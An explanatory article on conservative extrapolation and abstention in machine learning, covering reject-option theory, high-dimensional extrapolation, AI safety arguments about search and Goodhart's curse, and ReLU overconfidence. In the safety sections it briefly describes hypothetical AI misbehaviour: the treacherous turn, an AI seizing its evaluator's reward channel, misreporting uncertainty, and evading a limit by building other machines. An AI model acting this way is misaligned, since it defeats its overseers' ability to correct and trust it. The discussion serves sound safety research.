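# Conservative extrapolation from known data in machine learning

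## What it means to extrapolate conservatively

A classifier is a learned rule that assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", to each input. An algorithm builds the rule from labelled examples, which are always few compared with the inputs the classifier may later receive. Conservative extrapolation is the policy of labelling those later inputs only when they are close to examples that support the label. Otherwise, the classifier withholds the label, outputs "I don't know", or passes the question to a person. AI safety researchers took up this policy around 2016, though statistical work on declining to answer dates back to research on machine reading in the 1950s.

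A learner's training distribution is the source of its examples, described by how probable each input is. A distribution shift occurs when the inputs in use come from a different source or in different proportions. Learning theory offers guarantees that bound a classifier's expected error on new inputs by its performance on old ones. These guarantees assume no shift, so they generally stop holding when the test inputs come from a different distribution, as Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out in her post *conservative classifiers*.

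A learner searches among hypotheses, candidate rules that might explain its examples. Many hypotheses usually fit, so engineers customarily make the learner prefer simple ones through regularization, a penalty for complexity added to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty does not limit how much of the input space a simple rule assigns to a concept. Alex Turner's 2018 post *Open-Category Classification* observes that a flat boundary through the space of inputs is easy to describe, but the two regions it creates are far too large. An oversized region contains false positives, inputs that the classifier wrongly accepts as instances of a concept.

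### Seven numbers and four rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, illustrated the problem with a guessing game in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on a reference site that hosted much early writing on AI alignment. Someone has a numerical concept in mind. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in; 4, 14 and 28 are out. Four rules that fit all seven answers give quite different verdicts on numbers nobody has asked about:

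| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | −1 | 7 | 9 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | no | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no | no |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, and a learner with an ordinary preference for simplicity would choose it. It accepts −1, 101 and 9^999 because they are odd like the examples, however much they differ in other ways. The bare list is too narrow. It excludes any fifth member, so it is useless to a system that has to produce one, such as the AI in Yudkowsky's example that must cook a burrito. It also isn't simple, since it has to name every member separately.

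A conservative concept falls between these. It fits the examples, is reasonably simple, and classifies as few other things as possible as positive. Both middle rows qualify to some degree. Arbital ranks the primes as slightly more complicated and more conservative, but doesn't specify how much added complexity a smaller region is worth. A learner that must classify 9 has to settle that tradeoff, and its answer depends on how it does so. The ranking also depends on the learner's vocabulary, because "prime" is one word for a learner that already has the idea of divisibility and a long construction for one that doesn't.

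A reader asked in the comments on the page whether conservative extrapolation just means using a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Another commenter wrote the idea as a formula that weights false positives at 100 and false negatives at 1, and adds a penalty for complexity. On the seven numbers, "all odd numbers" produces no false positives, so the weight of 100 multiplies zero and the formula again selects the simplest rule. Heavier weights help only if the data contain negative examples that a greedy rule would get wrong, and every negative example here is even. The reply in the comments makes a similar point, that the data may be ambiguous in ways the designer does not know about, in which case the data lack the information needed to pick the intended rule. Staying very close to the positive examples is a way to act without that information.

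### Answering "no" and not answering

A learner can be conservative about 101 either by answering "no", as the three narrower rules do, or by abstaining, which means returning "I don't know" instead of a label.

Answering "no" is still a claim, and it is false if the person had all odd numbers in mind. Whether the mistake does harm depends on which label permits action. A kitchen robot that serves only what it classifies as food loses little by refusing an unfamiliar but edible fruit. If the classifier instead learns "poisonous" from a handful of known poisons, a tight boundary around them leads it to classify every new poison as safe. Abstaining avoids this error because the learner assigns neither label, but someone or something must then deal with the unanswered cases.

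Chow (1957) worked out when a machine that reads characters from checks and other documents should abstain rather than risk an error. He treated recognition as a decision problem in which the designer assigns a penalty to each outcome and minimises the expected total. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a correct answer. If the most probable label has a 7% chance of being wrong, the expected penalty for answering is 0.07, which is less than 0.1, so the machine answers. At a 15% chance of error it abstains. With these penalties, Chow's rule is to answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. If there are two labels, the machine answers "yes" when the probability of a positive is above 0.9, answers "no" when it is below 0.1, and otherwise abstains.

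*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the general rule as a theorem, under which a learner abstains whenever the expected loss from its prediction is at least the penalty for abstaining. Applying the rule doesn't always require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a penalty of 0.2, where a learner can answer once it has established that a probability exceeds 0.8, without determining whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A low penalty reduces coverage, the share of inputs on which the learner answers. If the penalty is above 0.5, a learner choosing between two labels never abstains, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

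All this assumes that the true probabilities are known. In practice, a classifier uses its own estimates, which are in doubt far from the training examples. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises where the labels overlap or where the type of model cannot fit the true boundary, and more data of the same sort may not fix it. Novelty means that the input is too dissimilar from anything in the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well enough when applied to estimated probabilities, but it accepts a novel input that happens to get a confident estimate.

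*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) rejects both ambiguous and novel inputs using conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%. For each possible label, the method measures how unusual the new input would be among past examples if it had that label, and drops the label if the result is too unusual. When there are two possible labels, the input is ambiguous if both remain and novel if neither does, so the method gives an answer only when one remains. The 95% guarantee covers all the sets together, not those answers alone. If 5% of all sets are wrong, 1% are empty and 60% contain one label, then the single-label sets must account for the other four percentage points of error, because a set with both labels is always right. Their error rate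 is therefore about 6.7%. The guarantee also requires every ordering of the examples, including the new one, to be equally probable, a condition that a distribution shift violates.

### What counts as far from the data

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a standard geometric definition of extrapolation, based on the convex hull of the training data. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, where the weights are never negative and add up to one. For numbers on a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting for a new input is interpolation if the input lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

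In high dimensions, the convex hull of the training data covers almost none of the space, so conservative extrapolation can't be defined simply by treating the hull as the limit of safe prediction. An explainer on Laura Ruis's site, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), illustrates this with a unit square of training points inside a three-by-three area. The square covers 1/9 of the area, the matching cube covers 1/27 of its space, and in ten dimensions the share is 1 in 59,049. More data helps only slowly. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points distributed uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At 100 dimensions that threshold is around eleven trillion examples, and a small photograph has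 thousands of dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data force a learner to extrapolate even when the distribution has not shifted.

Balestriero and colleagues tested two natural objections. The first is that real images might occupy a thin curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel patterns. They sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through a larger space, and found that keeping new points inside the hull still took exponentially more data as the space grew. The amount depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole curve. The second objection is that a trained network's internal representation might be more orderly than raw pixels. They took the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,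 uses to represent an image, and tested random selections of them. With 10 of the numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

A learner that abstained outside the hull would therefore abstain on nearly every ordinary test photograph, including many that classifiers label correctly. Balestriero and colleagues call for better geometric definitions that match how well a model performs. Points inside the hull can also be doubtful. In the guessing game, 9 lies between 5 and 13, but it is a doubtful case because every odd number among the examples is prime.

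An input's distance from the convex hull of the training data may be informative beyond whether the input falls inside it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the hull, and describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that approximations of certain functions of very many variables can stay stable well outside the training distribution, with an error that keeps shrinking as the approximation gets richer. The proof covers a class of functions defined by how they vary along their different variables, so a learner that lacks this information can't use the result directly. Extrapolation requires an assumption about the function being learned, because closeness to the data can't justify it alone.

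Under a better working definition, an input is unfamiliar (or "out-of-distribution", in the technical literature) if it differs from the training examples in some way that could matter to the answer. By that standard, −1 is unfamiliar because of its sign, 101 because of its size, and 9 because of its divisor. This definition is harder to apply than the one based on the hull, because the learner has to judge what could matter from the same examples that left the question open.

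### How the idea took shape

Chow returned to his rule in 1970, and a literature on the "reject option" followed. The AI safety version started from a different worry, which was how a design might break. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page that Yudkowsky and others edited until August 2017, recommends the computer security habit of asking how a design breaks before asking how it succeeds. Unlike a bridge builder, who needs to find one design that stands up, a cryptographer needs a design that withstands every attack, and so presumes each new scheme broken until it has survived a long effort to break it. The page also recommends treating exotic failures as serious bugs. Few people will ever give a classifier the number 9^999, but on this view a wrong answer there is evidence that the classifier has learned the wrong rule.

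*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, turned the worry into problems for machine learning. Two of its eight topics are "conservative concepts", which means training classifiers to exclude highly atypical cases, and "inductive ambiguity identification", which means getting a system to notice and report that its training data do not settle a case. The first corresponds to answering "no" and the second to abstaining. The agenda's standard is much stricter than Chow's, which allowed some errors and weighed them against abstentions. Its goal is a guarantee that after some period a system makes no significant mistakes, and it describes the 95% guarantee of conformal prediction as insufficient for that reason.

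In *conservative classifiers*, which Turner's reference list also dates to 2016, Taylor proposed that a system should abort rather than answer when an input is far more probable in use than in training. Turner published a first version of his proposal, *Ambiguity Detection*, on 1 March 2018, and then *Open-Category Classification*, which penalises a classifier for the volume of input space it claims. He writes in a footnote there that the AI safety mindset inspired the approach, in that the classifier tries to be "conservative in extrapolating from known data". Turner thus applies to the classifier itself a mindset that Arbital describes as a discipline for people who examine a design.

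*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, February 2020) later applied the word "conservative" to agents that act in the world. Outside the safety community, *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* uses the word for a model that abstains on inputs that are poorly represented in its training data.

### The working parts

A system that extrapolates conservatively needs a way to measure how close a new input is to the known examples in the respects that matter. It also needs a boundary or test that uses this measure to decide whether to label the input or abstain. Hendrickx and colleagues describe several places to put the test. A separate filter in front of the classifier works with any classifier but usually catches only novel inputs. A test applied to the classifier's output is only as good as the confidence score it uses. A single model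 can also learn both to label and to abstain, but this usually requires a new training method.

The remaining part is a response, which in a narrow concept is the label "no". A learner that abstains needs either a fallback (an action already known to be acceptable) or a mentor (a person or trusted system it can ask for the right answer).

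## Why AI safety researchers ask for it

AI safety researchers want conservative extrapolation mainly for AI systems that pursue a goal by searching through the things they could make or do for one that a classifier accepts. A spam filter, by contrast, only labels the messages that arrive. They argue that examples of a goal leave some of its properties unspecified, that a simple rule that fits the examples ignores those properties, and that a system searching for the best-scoring option then tends to push them to extremes.

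### What the examples leave out

Arbital's burrito problem is to get an advanced AI to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose the AI sees five burritos and five other objects, and none of the ten contains poison. A rule can separate the two groups perfectly without mentioning poison. Adding "and not poisonous" makes the rule longer without improving its fit, so a learner that prefers simple rules leaves the clause out.

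The obvious repair is to add a training example of a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, labeled "no". The learner may then exclude botulinum but still accept ricin. After a ricin example, it may still accept iodine-131, a radioactive isotope. This repair can't exclude hazards that the designer hasn't thought of.

The positive examples contain the missing information in another form, because all five burritos are free of every poison, including poisons the designer has never heard of. A concept that stays close to them in every respect the learner can represent will exclude poisoned burritos without any poisoned examples. Yudkowsky hopes that conservatism can let ordinary good examples like these replace some of the designer's work. But the five burritos also share properties that don't matter (perhaps they all came from one kitchen), and a concept that requires all of those properties rejects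 good burritos too, when the AI still has to be able to make a new one.

The concept must also apply to burritos and not to pictures of burritos. Two burritos can produce identical photographs when only one is poisonous, and no boundary around images can separate them, however tight it is. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the learner's model of what caused the images. This only helps if the model represents what is inside a burrito, and a system trained only on photographs may well not do that.

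Real classifiers do learn rules that ignore the object they are supposed to recognise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described an example in an interview with Aventine. Researchers gave image recognisers only a few pixels from around the edge of each picture, none showing the object, and in many cases the recognisers performed just as well. Background colour or texture had been enough to fit the training set. Taylor and colleagues retell a similar, older parable about a network that sorted tanks by the brightness of the photograph.

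### What search does with the gap

Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that must make screwdrivers after seeing detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. They want it to make a fairly average screwdriver, but tiny ones may be cheaper and easier to produce, and the simplest description of "screwdriver" may well include them. A concept that contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers is as useless as the bare list in the guessing game, because the system can't duplicate any of them to the precision of the scan.

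AI safety researchers start from a remark by Russell (2014) in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell writes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as in the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp.

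A hypothetical workshop has 100 kg of steel and aims to make as many screwdrivers as possible that the classifier accepts. It can make 1,000 at 100 g each or 100,000 at 1 g each. Size isn't part of the objective, but larger screwdrivers use more steel, so maximising the number drives the size down to the smallest the classifier will accept. Handle colour isn't part of the objective either, but maximising the number doesn't affect it as long as every paint costs the same. Russell's "often" is therefore accurate, because the pressure on an omitted variable depends on whether it trades off against what the objective counts. The burrito problem is milder in this respect, since no pressure favours poison as such, although spoiled meat is cheaper than fresh.

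Search can also make a system more likely to choose a wrongly accepted design than the classifier's error rate suggests. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 0.1% of candidate designs. One design drawn at random then has a 0.1% chance of being a false positive. Now suppose a system draws 1,000 designs at random and picks a false positive whenever there is one, because false positives are cheaper to make. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 is a false positive, and that the system therefore picks one, is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

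| Designs searched | Chance of ending on a false positive if 0.1% are wrongly accepted | The same chance if 0.001% are wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

Making the classifier 100 times more accurate lets it withstand only about 100 times as much search.

These illustrative figures assume independent draws. Designs from a single generator tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent tries, which lowers the chance of an error among them. A search that optimizes for the classifier's score doesn't draw at random and may reach an error much sooner. The figures also assume that a false positive would rank first, and this assumption matters even more. If the system ranked designs by something unrelated to the classifier's errors, the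 top-ranked design out of 1,000 would still be wrong only 0.1% of the time.

However, Arbital's *Context disaster* discusses a reason to expect a connection, which it calls Goodhart's curse. A score is an imperfect measure of what people value, so it equals the true value plus some error. Picking the highest score favours options with a high true value, but also options whose error greatly inflates their score. The effect gets worse as the range of options widens.

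Taylor's 2016 MIRI talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, gives an example from image classification. A classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a panda with 57% confidence. After Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made a tiny change to the image, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. A system searching for the image that this classifier scored as most likely to be a gibbon might well have picked the altered panda.

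Adding more negative examples is of limited help. For ordinary classification, the negatives in training need to resemble those met in use. When a system maximises the classifier's score, the negatives that matter are edge cases, which the training set often covers poorly. Taylor and colleagues point out that people may find these cases hard to label, and that many models trained on misleading examples remain vulnerable to others. They also consider training a critic to distinguish the AI's products from real examples, and requiring the AI to make products that the critic can't distinguish. They doubt this is feasible for complex objects, since a system may be able to detect much finer differences than it can manufacture. For example, an AI making screwdrivers would fail every time if it lacked the exact shades of paint used in the real ones.

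In the talk, Taylor offers conservative concepts as an alternative. A sandwich-making system that used one might reject some good sandwiches, but it is meant to avoid the riskier mistake of accepting sandwiches that are toxic, or too small or too large to be useful.

### Three named failures

Arbital proposes conservatism as a possible defence against three ways that search can spoil a goal, which it calls edge instantiation, unforeseen maximum and context disaster. Bill Hibbard's early proposal for giving AIs good goals illustrates all three. He suggested the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces.

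Edge instantiation means that the best-scoring option lies at an extreme of the possibilities, where people find it a very unnatural instance of the goal or no instance at all. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that this problem is systematic, not just bad luck with an ambiguous instruction. An object picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might be strange, but maximizing the number of smiles always selects a strange one, because the smallest object allows the most smiles.

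The same page uses a hypothetical sorcerer's apprentice to show why patches tend to fail. Someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workplace because more water scores higher. The designer then forbids it from moving more than 50 kg of material, so it stays within that limit by building other machines to flood the workplace. Next, the designer gives full marks for four buckets and no credit for more. The AI still floods the room, because repeatedly refilling the cauldron raises the probability that it is full from 99.9% to 99.99%. The argument assumes that a capable system won't pursue what people meant unless someone builds it to, and that human values are too complicated to write down in full.

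An unforeseen maximum occurs when a good option scores highest among those the designer considered, but the system can reach a bad one that scores higher. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives an example from the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing its sensory data. He expected this to produce science and art. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt long streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The encrypted stream looks random until the key arrives, and then it can be compressed to almost nothing, which is a huge gain.

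A context disaster happens when a system behaves well with few options but badly once it has more. A weak AI with Hibbard's goal might be able to earn smiles only by doing its job well. A more capable AI with the same goal could administer heroin, stretch people's mouths with steel fingers or make the molecular faces. Arbital compares tests on the weak AI to draws from one barrel, which give no statistical guarantee about draws from another. The system's own growing abilities cause this distribution shift.

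The three overlap. *Context disaster* treats edge instantiation as a special case of Goodhart's curse, and describes unforeseen maxima as a likely source of context disasters, since designers can remove only the bad options they foresee. A commenter on Arbital asked whether unforeseen maxima were distinct from edge instantiation.

Conservatism is supposed to help in each case by keeping the system close to what people have already approved. A system that stays in the middle of the approved range avoids extreme options. It also rules out by default options the designer never imagined, because they resemble nothing on the approved list. New abilities change little as long as the system keeps choosing options like the old ones. For Hibbard's goal, a conservative concept might accept only the smiles of actual humans experiencing pleasure.

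That would rule out the molecular faces, but Arbital doesn't call it a solution. A system that was also conservative in its methods might still dose people with heroin, since heroin already causes smiles. If the tighter concept still includes a few dangerous cases, enough searching may find them, so anyone who relies on conservatism to prevent a disaster needs it to have no loopholes.

Conservatism helps less against one kind of context disaster, the treacherous turn, in which the AI works out that its goals differ from its programmers' and behaves as they expect until they can no longer stop it. A tighter concept might prevent that difference in goals, but it can't expose one that already exists.

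### Why more training may not be enough

The burrito, screwdriver and smiling-faces examples are from 2016 or earlier, and AI systems now learn from far more data. In his 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that more data can't remove the problem. He reasons that developers presumably wouldn't release a system that behaved unacceptably in training, so if it misbehaves in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use.

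Plaut cites cases where such differences mattered. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from the original hospital. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed a self-driving car's collision with a pedestrian partly to the car's inability to identify someone crossing outside a normal crosswalk.

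Plaut thinks training can't cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment, and the world keeps changing, so a system may meet something that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Plaut also argues that a system can't be trained to always generalise correctly, using the example of a coffee-making robot trained only on counters with nothing on them but mugs and ingredients. In use, the robot finds a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with everything the robot has seen. A better learning algorithm can't settle the question, because the answer isn't in the data.

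The vase would be an easy case for a robot that had also learned from a large body of human writing, in which people are generally unhappy about broken vases. Plaut grants that including vases in training would fix this example. His argument depends on there always being others, and the coffee robot example doesn't show how common or harmful those are. The search calculation suggests one reason to take them seriously even if they are rare. A robot that happens to pass a vase may well not hit it. But if a robot is searching for the fastest way to move a mug and that route goes through the vase, its behavior depends on how it treats vases, which its training left open.

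Plaut doubts that people can supply the missing answers through constant supervision, since they would have to watch every system as deployment grows and react quickly enough to check each action. An AI supervisor could misgeneralise too. He concludes that a system should learn to recognise when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

Plaut concedes that many failures fall outside this argument. Some already occur in training, where developers either missed them because they were rare or found them and judged them acceptable. These involve no distribution shift, and staying close to the examples doesn't help. If one of the five burritos had contained a poison that nobody noticed, a conservative concept could allow burritos containing it. Several agents can also cause harm together even when each behaves safely on its own, and privacy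 problems seem to have little to do with distribution shift.

He also accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his approach as part of training an agent to be aligned, not as a way to catch one that is already working against its developers.

### Leaving caution to the learner

Paul Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, agreed that mistakes were worth avoiding but doubted that designers needed to work on conservative concepts to avoid them. In a comment on the burrito passage on 19 March 2016, he distinguished two hopes that he thought Yudkowsky was conflating. The first, which Christiano felt hopeless about, is that an AI will generalise "burrito" from examples as people intend. In the second, "burrito" means whatever an evaluator would accept given enough time, where the evaluator is a process that people can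 actually run to determine whether something is a burrito. The hope is then only that the AI doesn't make mistakes about what the evaluator would accept.

Christiano argued that with such an evaluator, making the AI cautious takes almost no extra work. Suppose the AI earns a reward of 1 for a burrito the evaluator accepts and 0 for anything else. It estimates that an ordinary burrito has a 99.9% chance of being accepted and a strange one 95%. An AI that maximises its expected reward will make the ordinary one without being told to be conservative. Christiano reasoned that if "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, then any agent able to learn it can use it to earn high reward. He acknowledged that techniques for identifying ambiguity might help avoid mistakes, and that building a good enough evaluator would mean solving several big research problems.

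Yudkowsky replied that he didn't understand parts of this and asked for clarification, but his questions amount to two objections. First, generalising conservatively from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal test for burritos, which would have to cover all the poisons that people could detect given enough computing power. Second, he asked whether Christiano was assuming that the evaluator was a physical machine that an AI could not cheat, either by seizing control of its reward channel or by using poisons the machine's builders didn't know about.

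Christiano answered that the difficulty depended mainly on how powerful the judge had to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge looked hard to build. If the judge only had to be modestly more powerful than the system making the burritos, the problem looked much less scary, because the judge could work on a small sample. A judge that checks 1% of burritos can use 50 times as many resources per burrito as the producer and still use only half as many overall. Christiano thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain. He didn't think one could just ask the judge to evaluate the burrito, and he said that finding a strategy that lets the judge win was probably the biggest open problem for his approach.

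Christiano's position therefore requires an evaluator that the AI can't tamper with and that stays accurate on whatever the AI proposes. The AI must also estimate the evaluator's verdicts well on unfamiliar inputs. If it wrongly puts the strange burrito at 99.99%, it makes that one, and Goodhart's curse suggests that such a mistake is likely in the recipe with the highest estimate out of thousands. Occasional checks can correct the AI later, but 99 burritos in 100 go out unchecked. That may be fine where a single error is tolerable, but it doesn't meet the zero-mistakes standard in Taylor and colleagues' agenda.

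Yudkowsky's position requires the examples to be good in every way that matters, and the AI's model of the world to represent those ways. It also requires a concept wide enough to include a sixth burrito but narrow enough to contain nothing dangerous that a strong search could find. As of 2016, nobody had shown that such concepts exist in general. Taylor and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, wrote that it was not yet clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether the concepts people would call conservative have enough in common to form a natural category.

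## How ordinary classifiers behave far from their training data

Ordinary training does not teach a classifier to withhold a label. A linear classifier, the simplest case, multiplies each feature of an input by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant to get a score. It labels the input "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The inputs that score zero form a flat boundary of the kind Turner criticised, which divides the whole input space in two. Training moves this boundary until it separates the examples well, but each side still extends to infinity, so a spam filter trained on emails with up to 20 links will also label an email with a million.

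### Confidence grows with distance from the boundary

Most classifiers also convert scores into probabilities. With two labels, the usual conversion is the logistic function, which turns a score s into 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose a classifier with one input, x, computes the score 2x − 1 and was trained only on examples with x between 0 and 1.

| x | Score | Confidence in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
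| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 19 | above 99.9999% |

The classifier is far more confident at 10, where it had no training examples, than at 1, where it had some. That isn't always a mistake. If x is a temperature and "yes" means that ice will melt, a higher x makes the answer more certain. But the confidence at 10 would be the same even if the true relationship reversed at 3, because the formula contains nothing about where the training examples were.

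With more than two labels, a classifier computes one score for each and usually applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the gaps between scores matter, and larger gaps mean more confidence. Multiplying the scores by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, raises the top label to 99.995%.

### Why ReLU networks become certain

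ReLU networks, a very common kind of deep network, make high-confidence predictions far from their training data, even though they can bend their boundaries around the examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU is short for "rectified linear unit", a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

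The proof starts from the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between passing and blocking, the network computes one linear formula plus a constant, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The units can pass or block in only finitely many combinations, so the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own formula. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

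Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray away from the origin. The ray can't leave a region and come back, because the region would then have to contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.

From then on, each label's score is a fixed slope times α, plus a constant. The label with the largest slope eventually has the highest score, and its margin over the others grows without limit. For example, if one label scores 0.5α − 3 and the other always scores 0, their scores are equal at α = 6. At α = 20, the gap is 7 and the confidence in the first label is 99.9%. As α grows further, that confidence approaches 100%.

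The theorem requires that no two labels have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It covers "almost any" direction because a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one where two labels tie for the steepest slope. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, and it doesn't specify how large they must become.

Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't solve the problem. A common correction for overconfidence divides every score by a constant, but dividing a gap that grows without limit by 10 doesn't stop it growing without limit, so Chow's rule still accepts these inputs. Comparing several ReLU networks doesn't help either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several standard measures of uncertainty, including ones that combine networks, also settle at fixed values as the features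 become extreme.

Some classifiers become unsure far from their training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each label's score from weighted bumps centred on the training examples, and each bump fades with distance. Far from every example, all scores approach zero, so the labels get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away a point must be for this to happen. For example, suppose there are ten labels, the bumps fade as e^(−r²) at distance r, and the absolute differences between any two labels' bump weights sum to at most 10. Every label then gets a probability between 9% and 11% at any point more than about 2.2 from all the examples. Hein and colleagues call finding a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

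### Training on noise

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues tested whether scaling would still make networks overconfident. They trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and small photographs in 10 and 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), then multiplied images of random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier ranged from 1.5 for digits to 28.1 for house numbers. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence.

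They tested two remedies. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images and trains the network to give every label equal probability on them. The second, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), does the same but replaces each noise image with the nearby image on which the network is most confident. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10% would mean no preference among the ten labels.

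| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Both remedies worked on noise without making the network less accurate on its own task, but only ACET still worked when the noise came from a search for inputs that would make the network confident. Neither remedy changed the result on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images but show other categories. A deployed system may well encounter inputs like these more often than noise.

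Scaling up inputs also still produced high confidence. With ACET, the median multiplier needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem. One attempt is the Natural Posterior Network, which outputs an amount of evidence with each prediction, based on a probability density over the network's features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) restates a theorem that this evidence tends to zero along almost any ray, given some conditions on the weights and the density. The proof again uses the fact that a ray eventually stays in one region. The features then grow without limit along the ray, and the density tends to zero.

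### Drifting towards a constant

Networks often behave less wildly on the unfamiliar inputs they receive in practice. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant tends to be close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input.

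The best constant prediction depends on the loss. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The best constant prediction then gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training set, which is 10% each for ten equally common labels. With squared error, the best constant is the average label. A network that predicts both a mean and a variance drifts towards the mean and variance of all its training labels.

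Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. The shifts included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet categories, skin images from patients in other countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new users. They measured each shift by training a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs, then averaging the probability it gave to the new inputs being new. A score of 0.5 means the classifier couldn't tell them apart, and 1 means it always could. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the constant under all three losses.

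The score measures how easily a set of inputs can be told apart from the training data, which can differ from how unfamiliar the inputs are. As Kang and colleagues note, a subset of the training data that shares one feature would score high even though the network should classify it well. For the Amazon result, their only one on text, they amplified the shift by keeping only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. These probably include many on which the network had low confidence, which could bring the average output closer to the constant even without any drift.

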